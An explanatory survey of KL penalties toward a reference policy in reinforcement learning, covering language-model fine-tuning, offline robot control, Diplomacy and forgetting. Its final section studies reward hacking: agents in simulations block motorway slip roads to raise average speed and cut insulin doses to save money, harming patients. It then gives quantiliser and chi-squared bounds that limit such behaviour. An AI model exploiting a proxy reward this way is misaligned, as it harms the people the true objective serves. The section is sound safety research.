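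Dymetman starts from the same formula and defends the objective. As β approaches zero with a correct-or-wrong reward, the best policy approaches the reference with its wrong answers removed. If the reference uses one correct method five times as often as another, the new policy will too. Dymetman treats these proportions as ideal, while GX-Chen and colleagues consider the imbalance a fault.

This part of the dispute is about what diversity should mean, but the formula also implies that, for any β, the best policy raises the probability of every correct answer. Its pass@k therefore cannot be lower than the original model's on any training problem. If a trained model's pass@k is lower on one of these problems, training has not reached the optimum.

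Dymetman attributes the miss to limits on what the model can represent. In a toy test, a policy wrote sequences of three tokens, and the nine sequences whose first and last tokens matched were correct. Each token could depend only on the one before it, so the policy could not use the first token when choosing the third. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it settled on one of them.

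Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reach a similar result by applying the formula to *strategies*, groups of answers that training strengthens or weakens together. They prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot stop the policy from concentrating on one strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. If the reference policy uses two strategies equally often, an advantage of 4.6β gives the better one 99% of the probability.

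Both analyses can be right. Suppose algebra succeeds 90% of the time and geometry 85%, the reference uses them equally, and β = 0.01. A policy that could adjust each answer's probability separately would keep correct answers of both kinds in a ratio of about 90 to 85. A policy that can only choose a method would favour algebra by e⁵, or about 148 to 1. A real model usually cannot tell in advance which derivations will fail, so it is probably closer to the second case.

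Penalties on actions make the problem worse. At β = 0.001, a penalty of 0.02 per call multiplies the odds of a correct answer, relative to a correct answer that uses one more call, by e²⁰, or about 500 million. Even the exact optimal policy then produces almost only the correct answers that use the fewest calls.

A larger β preserves diversity, but how much it hurts performance depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a KL penalty with a method that keeps rehearsing correct solutions found during training. On a planning task called PantryPlan, where the original model's solutions were already varied, the penalty with β = 0.3 scored 0.931 for diversity and 0.825 for pass@8, while rehearsal scored 0.557 and 0.797. On MathIR, the same penalty scored 0.099 for diversity and only 0.207 for pass@8, while rehearsal scored 0.039 and 0.816. *Benefits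 and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise concludes that the penalty helps when the original model is capable but can hold back learning when it is weak.

### Estimating the divergence from tokens

A language model has too many possible answers to compute the divergence exactly, so developers estimate it from samples. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes its log-ratio the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The trainer gets these by running both models on the same text.

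Three estimators of the divergence are common. They use u, the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the new policy's. The table shows their values for the earlier example, in which the agent searches with probability 0.9 and answers with probability 0.1, the reference gives each action probability 0.5, and the true divergence is 0.37.

| Estimator | Formula | If it searches | If it answers | Average |
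|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log u | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | ½ (log u)² | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | u − 1 − log u | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

On average, k1 and k3 give the true divergence, but k2 does not. Developers often choose k3 because it is never negative and has low variance, but its variance is low only when the policies are close. In this example, k1 and k3 have almost the same standard deviation, about 0.66 and 0.67. If the agent searched with probability 0.55, their standard deviations would be 0.1 and 0.0007, and k2 would have almost no bias.

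### Why placement matters

An estimate of the penalty can be right on average and still train the policy in the wrong direction. Changing the model's parameters changes both the estimate for a given answer and which answers the model gives. When the estimate is part of the reward, the trainer treats it as a fixed score and accounts only for the change in which answers the model gives. Putting it in the loss, which the trainer differentiates directly, accounts only for the change in the estimate for a given answer.

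*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derived the gradients for k1 and k3 and tested them on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Estimator and place | What the average update reduces | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Broke down |
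| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the gradient averages to zero and adds only noise. The search example shows how k3 fails in the reward. The agent now answers less often than the reference, but k3 penalises answering by 2.39 and searching by only 0.14, so the agent learns to answer even less. With k1, answering earns a bonus of 1.61, which pulls the agent back towards the reference.

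Ouyang and colleagues followed the older practice of subtracting the token log-ratio from the reward, which uses the k1 estimator. GRPO normally puts the k3 estimator in the loss, where it estimates reverse KL but produces updates that reduce forward KL at each token. A GRPO experiment described as testing reverse KL may therefore have tested something closer to forward KL, which is another reason to be careful with comparisons of the two directions.

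Shah and colleagues got better results with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain for the 7-billion-parameter model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside its training. For the other model, the gain was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

Unlike k1, the squared estimator k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence but gives the correct reverse-KL gradient when it is applied to the log-ratio of a whole answer and placed in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found k2 the most stable of the three estimators for diffusion language models, which refine a passage repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right.

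These gradient results assume that the current policy produced the samples. When an older copy produced them, all four arrangements in the table are biased.

### A reference that moves

A fixed reference limits how far the policy can move in total, while a moving reference limits how far it can move at each update. For example, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the KL divergence between each policy and its predecessor. PPO clips the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities for a similar purpose.

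The closed formula shows why such a limit need not constrain the final policy. If each round uses the previous round's best policy as its reference, the exponential factors multiply. Four rounds at β = 1 multiply the original probabilities by exp(4r), which gives the same policy as a fixed reference at β = 0.25. After n rounds, the effective weight is β/n, so the original policy constrains the learned policy less as training continues.

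The reference can also be a summary of recent behaviour. In Wang, Ma and colleagues' *MIFLOW* (2026), a simulated robot learns a distribution over its recent actions and receives a larger penalty for actions that are rare in that distribution. The method is meant to stop the policy from shifting too quickly towards actions whose high estimated returns have been poorly tested. Average returns improved on several of six control tasks, but the experiments did not measure whether the estimates became more accurate.

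*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the policy that generated the data as the reference. A tool-using agent may take minutes to finish a run, so developers let one copy of the model, the *sampler*, keep producing runs while they train a newer copy. The two copies also differ because text-generation software and training software compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. The usual correction weights each sample by the ratio of the two copies' probabilities and clips extreme ratios, which biases the update.

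With the sampler as reference, the logarithm of the closed formula gives one equation for each answer y to a prompt x:

β log [ π(y|x) / π_sampler(y|x) ] = R(x, y) − c(x)

Here c(x) is β log Z. Zhang's method fits this equation to the recorded answers by least squares, so it needs no ratio weights or clipping. In the three-action example at β = 1, c is 0.56. Action C has a reward of 2, so its target log-ratio is 2 − 0.56 = 1.44, which raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.21.

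c(x) is hard to estimate because it depends on every possible answer. A token-by-token version replaces it with a divergence between the sampler's and the trainer's next-token probabilities, which is easy to estimate. The method can then learn from one run per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group of runs for each prompt.

### Do language-model developers still use the penalty?

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL term. The recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo leave it out, as do the GRPO variants Dr. GRPO and DAPO. According to Dymetman, the main argument is that the penalty is too conservative for training long chains of reasoning. Dropping it also avoids running the reference model on every answer.

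*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for keeping the penalty. The paper describes training a trillion-parameter model to reason without human-written examples, but it tests the penalty on a model with 104 billion parameters. Without the penalty, the gap between the probabilities computed by the training software and those computed by the generation software kept growing, entropy fell sharply, and the reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, the gap stayed small and the reward rose steadily.

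Tang and colleagues' main recipe used k3 with β = 0.0001 and updated the reference every 400 steps. At such a low weight, the penalty hardly changes the best policy, so it probably helped by limiting drift during training. They especially needed that help because the algorithm they had chosen strengthens rare tokens aggressively and was the least stable of the four they compared. In a separate test, training failed within about 800 steps when they did not correct for the mismatch between the two pieces of software.

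They dropped the penalty after the first stage. They retrained the original model on shortened versions of its best answers, which reduced the mismatch, and then resumed reinforcement learning without a KL term. The trillion-parameter model's score on AIME 2026 rose from 88.1% to 92.5% during this resumed training. They did not repeat it with a penalty for comparison, so the rise shows only that training could succeed without one.

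Experiments by Shah and colleagues also suggest that the penalty matters most when samples are out of date. When they trained on answers from older copies of a model, runs without a KL term became unstable, while k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training steady. However, when Huang and colleagues trained models from two families with five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty, accuracy eventually dropped abruptly under all five.

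## What is gained by staying close to earlier or human behaviour?

A policy that stays close to a reference gives up some reward, so the reference has to supply something that the reward leaves out. In offline learning, the recorded behaviour shows which actions the agent has evidence about. Human play and driving follow conventions that an agent may never discover by practising alone. A trained language model has abilities that the reward for a new task does not measure.

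### Why untried actions look better than they are

Each record in an offline data set holds a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Many methods train two networks on such records. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in state s. The *actor* is the policy, which learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. For each record, the trainer moves the critic's estimate towards

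r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in s′. This is *bootstrapping*, learning one estimate from another. The records supply r and s′, but a′ comes from the policy, and the data may contain no example of a′ in any state like s′.

Suppose every record of a robot near a wall shows it braking, which is worth 5. Accelerating there is worth 0, but the critic estimates 8 because its data includes acceleration only on open ground. The actor therefore learns to accelerate. One step earlier in the records, the robot was rolling towards the wall with a reward of 0. With γ = 0.99, the critic's target for that step is 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, instead of the 4.95 it would be with braking. The critic now overrates an action that does appear in the data. The step before that gets a target of 7.84, and the error keeps spreading back through the run. An offline agent learns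 only from the records, so it cannot correct the error by accelerating near the wall and observing the result.

Picking the action with the highest estimated value can lead to overestimation even when the critic's errors average zero. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5. If picking the highest estimate adds an error of 1 in every state and the discount factor is 0.99, the total error e satisfies e = 0.99(e + 1), so it grows to 99. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes the result as ranging from a very poor policy to a complete breakdown of learning.

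### Penalising distance from the recorded behaviour

In the framework of Wu and colleagues, the *behaviour-regularised actor-critic* (BRAC), the actor maximises the critic's estimate minus a penalty:

E[ Q(s, a) ] − β D(π, π_b)

Here π_b is the behaviour policy, which the trainer can estimate by fitting a network to the recorded actions. The framework has two versions, which differ in how they train the critic. *Policy regularisation* leaves the critic's target as it was. A *value penalty* also subtracts the distance in the next state from the target:

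r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − β D(π, π_b) ]

Suppose the penalty near the wall is 2, which is too small to stop the robot accelerating. Under a value penalty, the target for the previous step falls from 7.92 to 5.94. Under policy regularisation, the target stays at 7.92, so the robot has no reason to avoid the state where it will do something untested.

To compare the two versions, Wu and colleagues partly trained four simulated robots and recorded a million steps from each, under five levels of added noise. The table gives the returns for one noise level. At that level, about 40% of the steps came from the partly trained policy, 40% from the same policy with one action in ten chosen at random, and 20% from random actions alone. "Cloning" means copying the recorded actions, and "no penalty" is a standard actor-critic algorithm.

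| Robot | Partly trained policy | Cloning | No penalty | Policy regularisation (KL) | Value penalty (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | 1,300 | −1,109 | 2,247 | 2,530 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 3,206 | 6,174 | 6,116 | 6,212 |
| Hopper | 1,202 | 129 | 662 | 1,925 | 2,360 |
| Walker | 1,439 | 1,092 | 214 | 2,990 | 3,175 |

On three of the robots, the algorithm with the value penalty earned roughly twice the return of the partly trained policy; without a penalty, it failed. On Ant data without added noise, the unpenalised algorithm's estimates grew until they overflowed. On HalfCheetah, however, the algorithm did just as well without a penalty.

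Most of the finer design choices made little difference. KL divergence worked about as well as two other measures of distance. A fixed β did slightly better than one adjusted during training to meet a limit. Taking the lower estimate of two critics worked a good deal better than using one, but four were only marginally better than two. The value penalty usually did slightly better than policy regularisation but was slightly more sensitive to its settings.

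Tuning mattered more. KL looked worse than it was when Wu and colleagues used it with the best settings for another distance measure. They tuned each variant by running its policies in the simulator, which a designer with only recorded data cannot do. The critic's own estimates did not show which settings gave the best policy. The returns in the table are therefore what a well-tuned penalty can achieve, and a designer working offline may get less.

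### A version with one extra term

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the method to a single addition. They began with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm whose policy gives one definite action π(s) in each state. In their version, TD3+BC, the actor maximises the average over the records of

w Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The second term is the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. It needs no estimate of the behaviour policy and leaves the critic's target unchanged, so it is a form of policy regularisation.

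The difficulty is choosing w. Each component of an action lies between −1 and 1, so its squared distance is never more than 4, but Q can be any size, depending on the rewards. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

w = 2.5 / (average of |Q|)

Dividing the whole objective by w shows that the penalty weight β is 40% of the average absolute value. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, both Q and β grow tenfold and the best policy stays the same. (The paper writes λ for w, but there it multiplies the value and not the penalty.)

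D4RL is a benchmark of recorded robot data on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. TD3+BC's scores on 15 of its data sets added up to 979, compared with 595 for behaviour cloning and 975 for the best rival, which took more than three times as long to train. Almost none of the gain over cloning came from expert data for HalfCheetah and Hopper, where cloning already scored above 100. On data from a mediocre Walker policy, TD3+BC scored 80, compared with 11 for cloning. The method is most useful when the data contain good actions mixed with poor ones.

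Changing the constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made practically no difference. At 1, which favours imitation, and at 4, which favours the critic, scores fell on some tasks. With every offline method in the comparison, a finished policy often did much worse in its worst episode than on average. TD3 trained by practice varied much less between episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a strong baseline.

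### Data with more than one good action

A squared-distance penalty works badly when people solve the same problem in different ways. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). Driving straight at the obstacle (0) gives an average squared distance of 1. Passing on either side gives an average of 2, because half the drivers are 2 units away. The penalty is therefore lowest for driving straight at the obstacle, which none of the drivers did.

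Newer methods address this with *diffusion* and *flow* policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps. Such a policy can put half its actions on each side of the obstacle and none in the middle. However, these policies are slower because every action takes several passes through the network, in both training and use.

Liang, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moment Matching Q-Learning*, shorten the process by training a network to jump from any noise level to any lower one, so that it can produce an action in one step or a few. Jumps from two nearby noise levels to the same lower level should produce the same distribution of results, and the training loss measures how far the two distributions differ. This loss replaces the squared distance. The rest of the objective is the one in BRAC, a critic's estimate plus a term that keeps the policy near the data. Liang and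 colleagues report D4RL scores comparable to those of earlier methods with less computation, and better results when the agent goes on to practise after offline training. The newer policies change how closeness to the data is defined more than they change the reason for staying close.

### When it is enough to stay within the data

The *support* of the behaviour policy is the set of actions it takes with more than negligible probability. A support constraint restricts the new policy to these actions but lets it choose freely among them. This is looser than a KL penalty, which also penalises the policy for changing how often it takes each one.

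The difference matters when good actions are rare. Suppose the data for one state show a common action worth 0 in 95% of cases and a rare action worth 10 in 5%. A third action never occurs, but the fitted behaviour policy gives it a probability of 0.0001 and the critic wrongly rates it at 20. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives these probabilities:

| β | Common action | Rare good action | Overrated action |
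|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 2.2 | 14.5% | 71.9% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 27.9% | 0.4% |

The agent acts on the critic's error when β is low and stays with the common action when β is high, so no value of β gives the good action a probability above about 72%. A rule that excludes every action with a probability below 1% and picks the best of the rest would always choose the good action.

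*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) approximates such a rule with a penalty of −β log π_b(π(s)|s), which is large only where the data are sparse. It scales the value term as TD3+BC does. In the example, a policy that must pick one action would choose the good one at any β between 1.6 and 3.4. This policy does better than the KL optimum because a KL penalty also rewards randomness, which spreads the policy over all three actions.

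Wu and colleagues briefly tried two distances designed to match only the support and saw no clear benefit. They suspect that noise in their data led the robots into many different states without producing many different actions in any one state. If so, the looser rule would have allowed little extra freedom. They expect it to matter more in problems with few states, where the data can include many different actions for the same state.

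### Conventions that practice alone does not find

Many game-playing agents learn by *self-play*, playing against copies of themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, self-play can in principle reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. This guarantee does not hold when players need to cooperate. There may be many ways to cooperate that work equally well among copies, and people use only a few. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow human custom even if its own solution would work just as well among identical cars.

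A KL penalty for departing from human behaviour can help an agent coordinate with people. Suppose two cars reach a junction together and each driver gives way either to the right or to the left. Both get a reward of 1 if they follow the same rule and 0 if they don't. Agents trained by self-play can settle on either rule and earn the full reward. But if 95% of human drivers give way to the right, an agent that learned to give way to the left will fail with nearly all of them.

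Now add a KL penalty for departing from the human policy. If the agent's copies give way to the right with probability p, the agent's best policy has odds of

(0.95 / 0.05) × exp( (2p − 1) / β )

of doing the same. At β = 0.2, the only solution in which all copies follow this best policy is to give way to the right almost always. At β = 0.1, copies that give way to the left 99.9% of the time have no reason to change, because agreeing with each other is worth more than the penalty. A weak penalty therefore helps only if training starts near the human convention.

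### Human-regularised play in Diplomacy

The best evidence involving real people comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same time. Units can support other players' moves, and it is hard to win without cooperating. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

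DORA, an earlier Diplomacy agent trained by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played badly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA's most likely orders matched human ones only 29% of the time, compared with 38% for a variant that started from human data.

Their own method applies a penalty while the agent is choosing its move. A network trained to imitate human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, and a second network estimates how good each combination would be. A search then adjusts all the players' policies repeatedly, with each player i maximising

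uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − β KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the expected game result, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies and τᵢ is the imitation policy. At β = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. At β = 0.001, it beat a search without the penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

An agent optimised to win can be as human-like as one trained by imitation. In chess, a related search method raised the accuracy of predicting strong players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, probably because strong players plan ahead and the imitation network does not. When regularisation towards the human policy was weakest, accuracy fell to 52.4%.

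Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then built the penalty into self-play training. The simulated players draw their β from a range of values, so the agent faces some that play much as people do and others that mainly try to win. The agent uses a low β for its own moves, so it expects human-like behaviour from others but is only loosely held to it itself. The human reference stays fixed throughout training.

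Two versions of the agent, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The ranking covers the 43 participants, including agents, who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error. An even split of the points would give each player about 14%.

| Participant | Games | Average score | Rank by rating |
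|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-rated person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Diplodocus-High scored nearly three standard errors above DORA, which is good evidence that human data help. The gap between Diplodocus-High and the best human players could easily be due to chance, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. Diplodocus-High's lead over BRBot could too. BRBot learned to exploit a fixed imitation of human play and had no penalty on its own moves. The tournament is therefore clearer evidence for having some model of people than for using this particular penalty.

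Games among agents separate the two better. Against a mixed group of programs, the Diplodocus agents scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, each with a standard error of 1%. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the advantage over BRBot partly to training against more realistic opponents, since a policy that purely imitates people makes blunders that people would avoid. Three expert players judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as one they would most like to cooperate with.

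Starting from human play is not enough to keep an agent close to it during training. An agent that began from an imitation policy but had no penalty moved further from human play as training continued, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and stayed close. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same principle to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, by always measuring distance from the original human policy so that the agent does not drift from human conventions.

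### Keeping earlier abilities

A model trained on a new task often gets worse at old ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They taught a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use in separate runs, and taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. They then tested the models' abilities outside the new task.

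How much a model forgets depends on its training settings, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, then compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning matched it on the new task only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so something else kept these models close to where they started.

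To test what predicts forgetting, one experiment used a small task with many correct solutions. A network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind, so "2" or "8" was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and its later accuracy on clothing measured how much it forgot. Forgetting followed a single curve against the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the new task. This curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the network's weights had moved. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

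Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its original behaviour because it learns from the model's own answers. Suppose a network is shown a 4 and any even digit counts as correct. It originally answers "4" with probability 0.5, "2" with 0.199, "8" with 0.001 and an odd digit with 0.3. Reinforcing its correct answers removes the odd digits and keeps the even digits in the same proportions, at a reverse KL of log(1/0.7), or 0.36. Supervised training in which the label is always "8" is equally correct but produces a reverse KL of log(1/0.001), or 6.9. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a correct-or-wrong reward reaches the fully correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the original policy.

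A further experiment shows that this is more than a correlation. When the network was fine-tuned with supervision on the correct labels calculated to change it least, it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. On this small task at least, forgetting depended more on what the network learned to output than on which algorithm trained it.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the KL penalty by training models of up to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, once with a penalty weight of β = 0.05 and once with no penalty. The trade-off between new skill and forgetting was about the same, except for Llama models that learned to follow instructions. The choice of training data mattered far more. On arithmetic puzzles, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised one model's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by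 36.4. GRPO raised the same model's accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Staying close therefore seems to protect old abilities, but most of the closeness comes from learning from the model's own answers, and an explicit penalty often adds little.

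### How well does distance predict forgetting?

Later work casts doubt on KL divergence as a general predictor. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation after training on the KUP data set, but often a negative one after training on BioASQ. Each correlation is based on only six trained models, so these results are too weak to refute the pattern, but they do show that 71% should not be expected everywhere.

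One likely reason is that the KL divergence on a new task is only indirect evidence about old ones. A model can change little on chemistry questions and a great deal on requests for poems. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how much return a model can lose on an old task, but the limit depends on the divergence measured on text from that old task. The usual GRPO penalty is computed only on prompts from the new task, so it prevents forgetting only when the two kinds of prompt are similar. This may also explain why Chen and colleagues saw so little effect from adding the penalty.

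Comparing only outputs may also miss changes inside the model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter model after both kinds of training on science questions. With reinforcement learning, the model kept more of its original circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

Reinforcement learning also offers only partial protection against forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), models trained with ordinary GRPO lost the ability to solve some problems of the kind they were practising and did not regain it. Replaying earlier successful answers better preserved the range of problems the models could solve in up to 128 attempts. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to treat replay differently in supervised training and reinforcement learning.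 If old and new behaviour hardly overlap, supervised training on new examples alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero, and mixing in 10% old examples restores it to 10%. Reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour without replay if the training target already includes it. Replay then only makes up for old behaviour missing from small batches.

### When the reference is poor

In all of these uses, the agent inherits the faults of its reference along with its strengths. This is clearest with the random data in D4RL, where Fujimoto and Gu's TD3+BC scored only 1.4 with the Walker because staying near random actions rarely leads to walking. On some of the random data sets, the algorithm could do well without its imitation term, which it needed almost everywhere else.

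A competent demonstration can be just as limiting if it shows a different task. *Regularized Soft Actor-Critic for Behavior Transfer Learning* (Tan, Tian and Denoyer, 2022) trained an agent in a video game to hit another car at the far corner of the map while imitating a driver who circled backwards in the near half. With no reward for imitation, the agent earned 0.96 on its mission. With an imitation reward of 0.1, it earned 0.92 and picked up some of the driver's style, but at 0.2 it earned −0.24 and no longer completed the mission. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact threshold means little, but the sudden drop makes sense because full imitation makes the mission impossible.

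A lower β reduces this drawback but weakens the protection, and a support constraint helps if the poor data contain at least some good actions. Diplodocus avoids part of the problem by applying the strong penalties mainly to its model of the other players, where human mistakes are useful information, and hardly at all to its own moves.

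## Does staying close to a reference policy prevent reward hacking?

A reference policy with ordinary faults can still protect against a bad reward. In traffic simulations from *Correlated Proxies*, an agent steered a few self-driving cars among human drivers, and its proxy reward was average speed. The agent learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway. Traffic already on the motorway sped up, which raised the average, while the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely. Human drivers make plenty of mistakes but hardly ever block slip roads like this, so a penalty for departing from human driving should discourage the agent from doing it. How well that works depends on how the penalty measures distance from the reference policy and on how rarely that policy itself causes harm.

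### Sampling good actions instead of choosing the best one

Taylor (2016) derived the simplest guarantee of this kind for an agent called a *quantiliser*. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by the proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, explains the motive with the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market. If the agent simply maximises its winnings, it has no regard for whether it crashes the market.

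Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the proxy leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. The quantiliser divides the reference probability of each action it keeps by q, so its expected harm is

Σ_kept [ π_ref(a) / q ] c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_all π_ref(a) c(a)

The sum on the right includes more actions, and none of them can lower it. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference policy.

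Suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's actions crashes the market, doing 1,000 units of harm, and the rest do no harm. The reference policy's expected harm is 1. If the crash scores highest on the proxy, a maximiser always chooses it and does 1,000 units of harm. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses it 1% of the time, for an expected harm of 10.

The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful, but the reference policy must seldom take them. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the reference is human behaviour: people may forget to penalise some possible failures when they write a reward, but they are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

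Quantilising limits an agent's ability. If people succeed at a task once in a million attempts, a quantiliser that succeeds reliably needs a q of about one in a million, and the bound then allows a million times the expected harm of people attempting the task. Long tasks cause a similar problem. An agent that quantilises each of ten steps separately at q = 0.1 can multiply the expected harm by ten billion, so it has to rank whole plans instead. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequential decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy.

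A limit on KL divergence is weaker than this bound because it can still let a single action become far more likely. At q = 0.1, the quantiliser's KL divergence from the reference is log(1/q), or 2.30, and no action becomes more than ten times as likely. Another policy with a slightly lower divergence, 2.26, could raise the probability of a single action from one in a million to 20%, a factor of 200,000.

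### How much regularisation a flawed proxy needs

*Correlated Proxies* takes into account how good the proxy is, which a quantiliser's guarantee does not. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Average speed in traffic is an example, because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys when people drive normally.

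The relevant distance is between *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure μ gives how often it visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. The paper compares two of them with the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = E_π[ μ_π(s,a) / μ_base(s,a) ] − 1

This is the ratio of how often the new policy visits a pair to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. It is infinite if the new policy visits a pair that the base policy never visits.

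Let P be the new policy's gain in proxy return over the base policy, and T its gain in true return. Measure each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The paper's main theorem is

T ≥ (1/r) [ P − √(1 − r²) √χ² ]

We can prove this by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Averaging over the new policy's visits gives P = rT + √(1 − r²) E, where P, T and E are the averages of the proxy, the true reward and the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E is at most √χ², and solving for T gives the theorem.

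Maximising the right-hand side amounts to maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², with

λ = σ √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. (The paper uses λ for this weight, which here multiplies a distance and not a cost.) A correlation of 0.5 calls for a weight of 0.87σ and a correlation of 0.9 for 0.44σ. At χ² = 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of 0.27 standard deviations in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

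Applying the rule is harder because the correlation r depends on the true reward. Designers could estimate r by asking people to judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but a small sample may miss rare and very bad states that lower it. The theorem also does not guarantee that any policy beats the base policy. If no policy makes the right-hand side positive, the safe choice is to keep the base policy.

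### Similar actions can lead to very different states

The usual KL penalty compares the new policy's action probabilities with the reference policy's in the states that the new policy reaches. It does not account for whether the reference policy would ever have reached those states.

One of the paper's environments simulates patients with type 1 diabetes, and the agent decides how much insulin to give them. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. The trained policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so the two had similar action probabilities. Over time, these small differences moved typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures would be large for this policy because it reflects the change in glucose levels.

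Suppose a robot walks along a ledge for 100 steps and cannot climb back if it falls. The reference policy falls with probability 0.1% at each step, and the new policy with probability 1%. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.014, but the chance of falling at some point rises from 10% to 63%. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

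The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, because the whole answer counts as a single action. It applies again when a language model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its actions then affect its later inputs.

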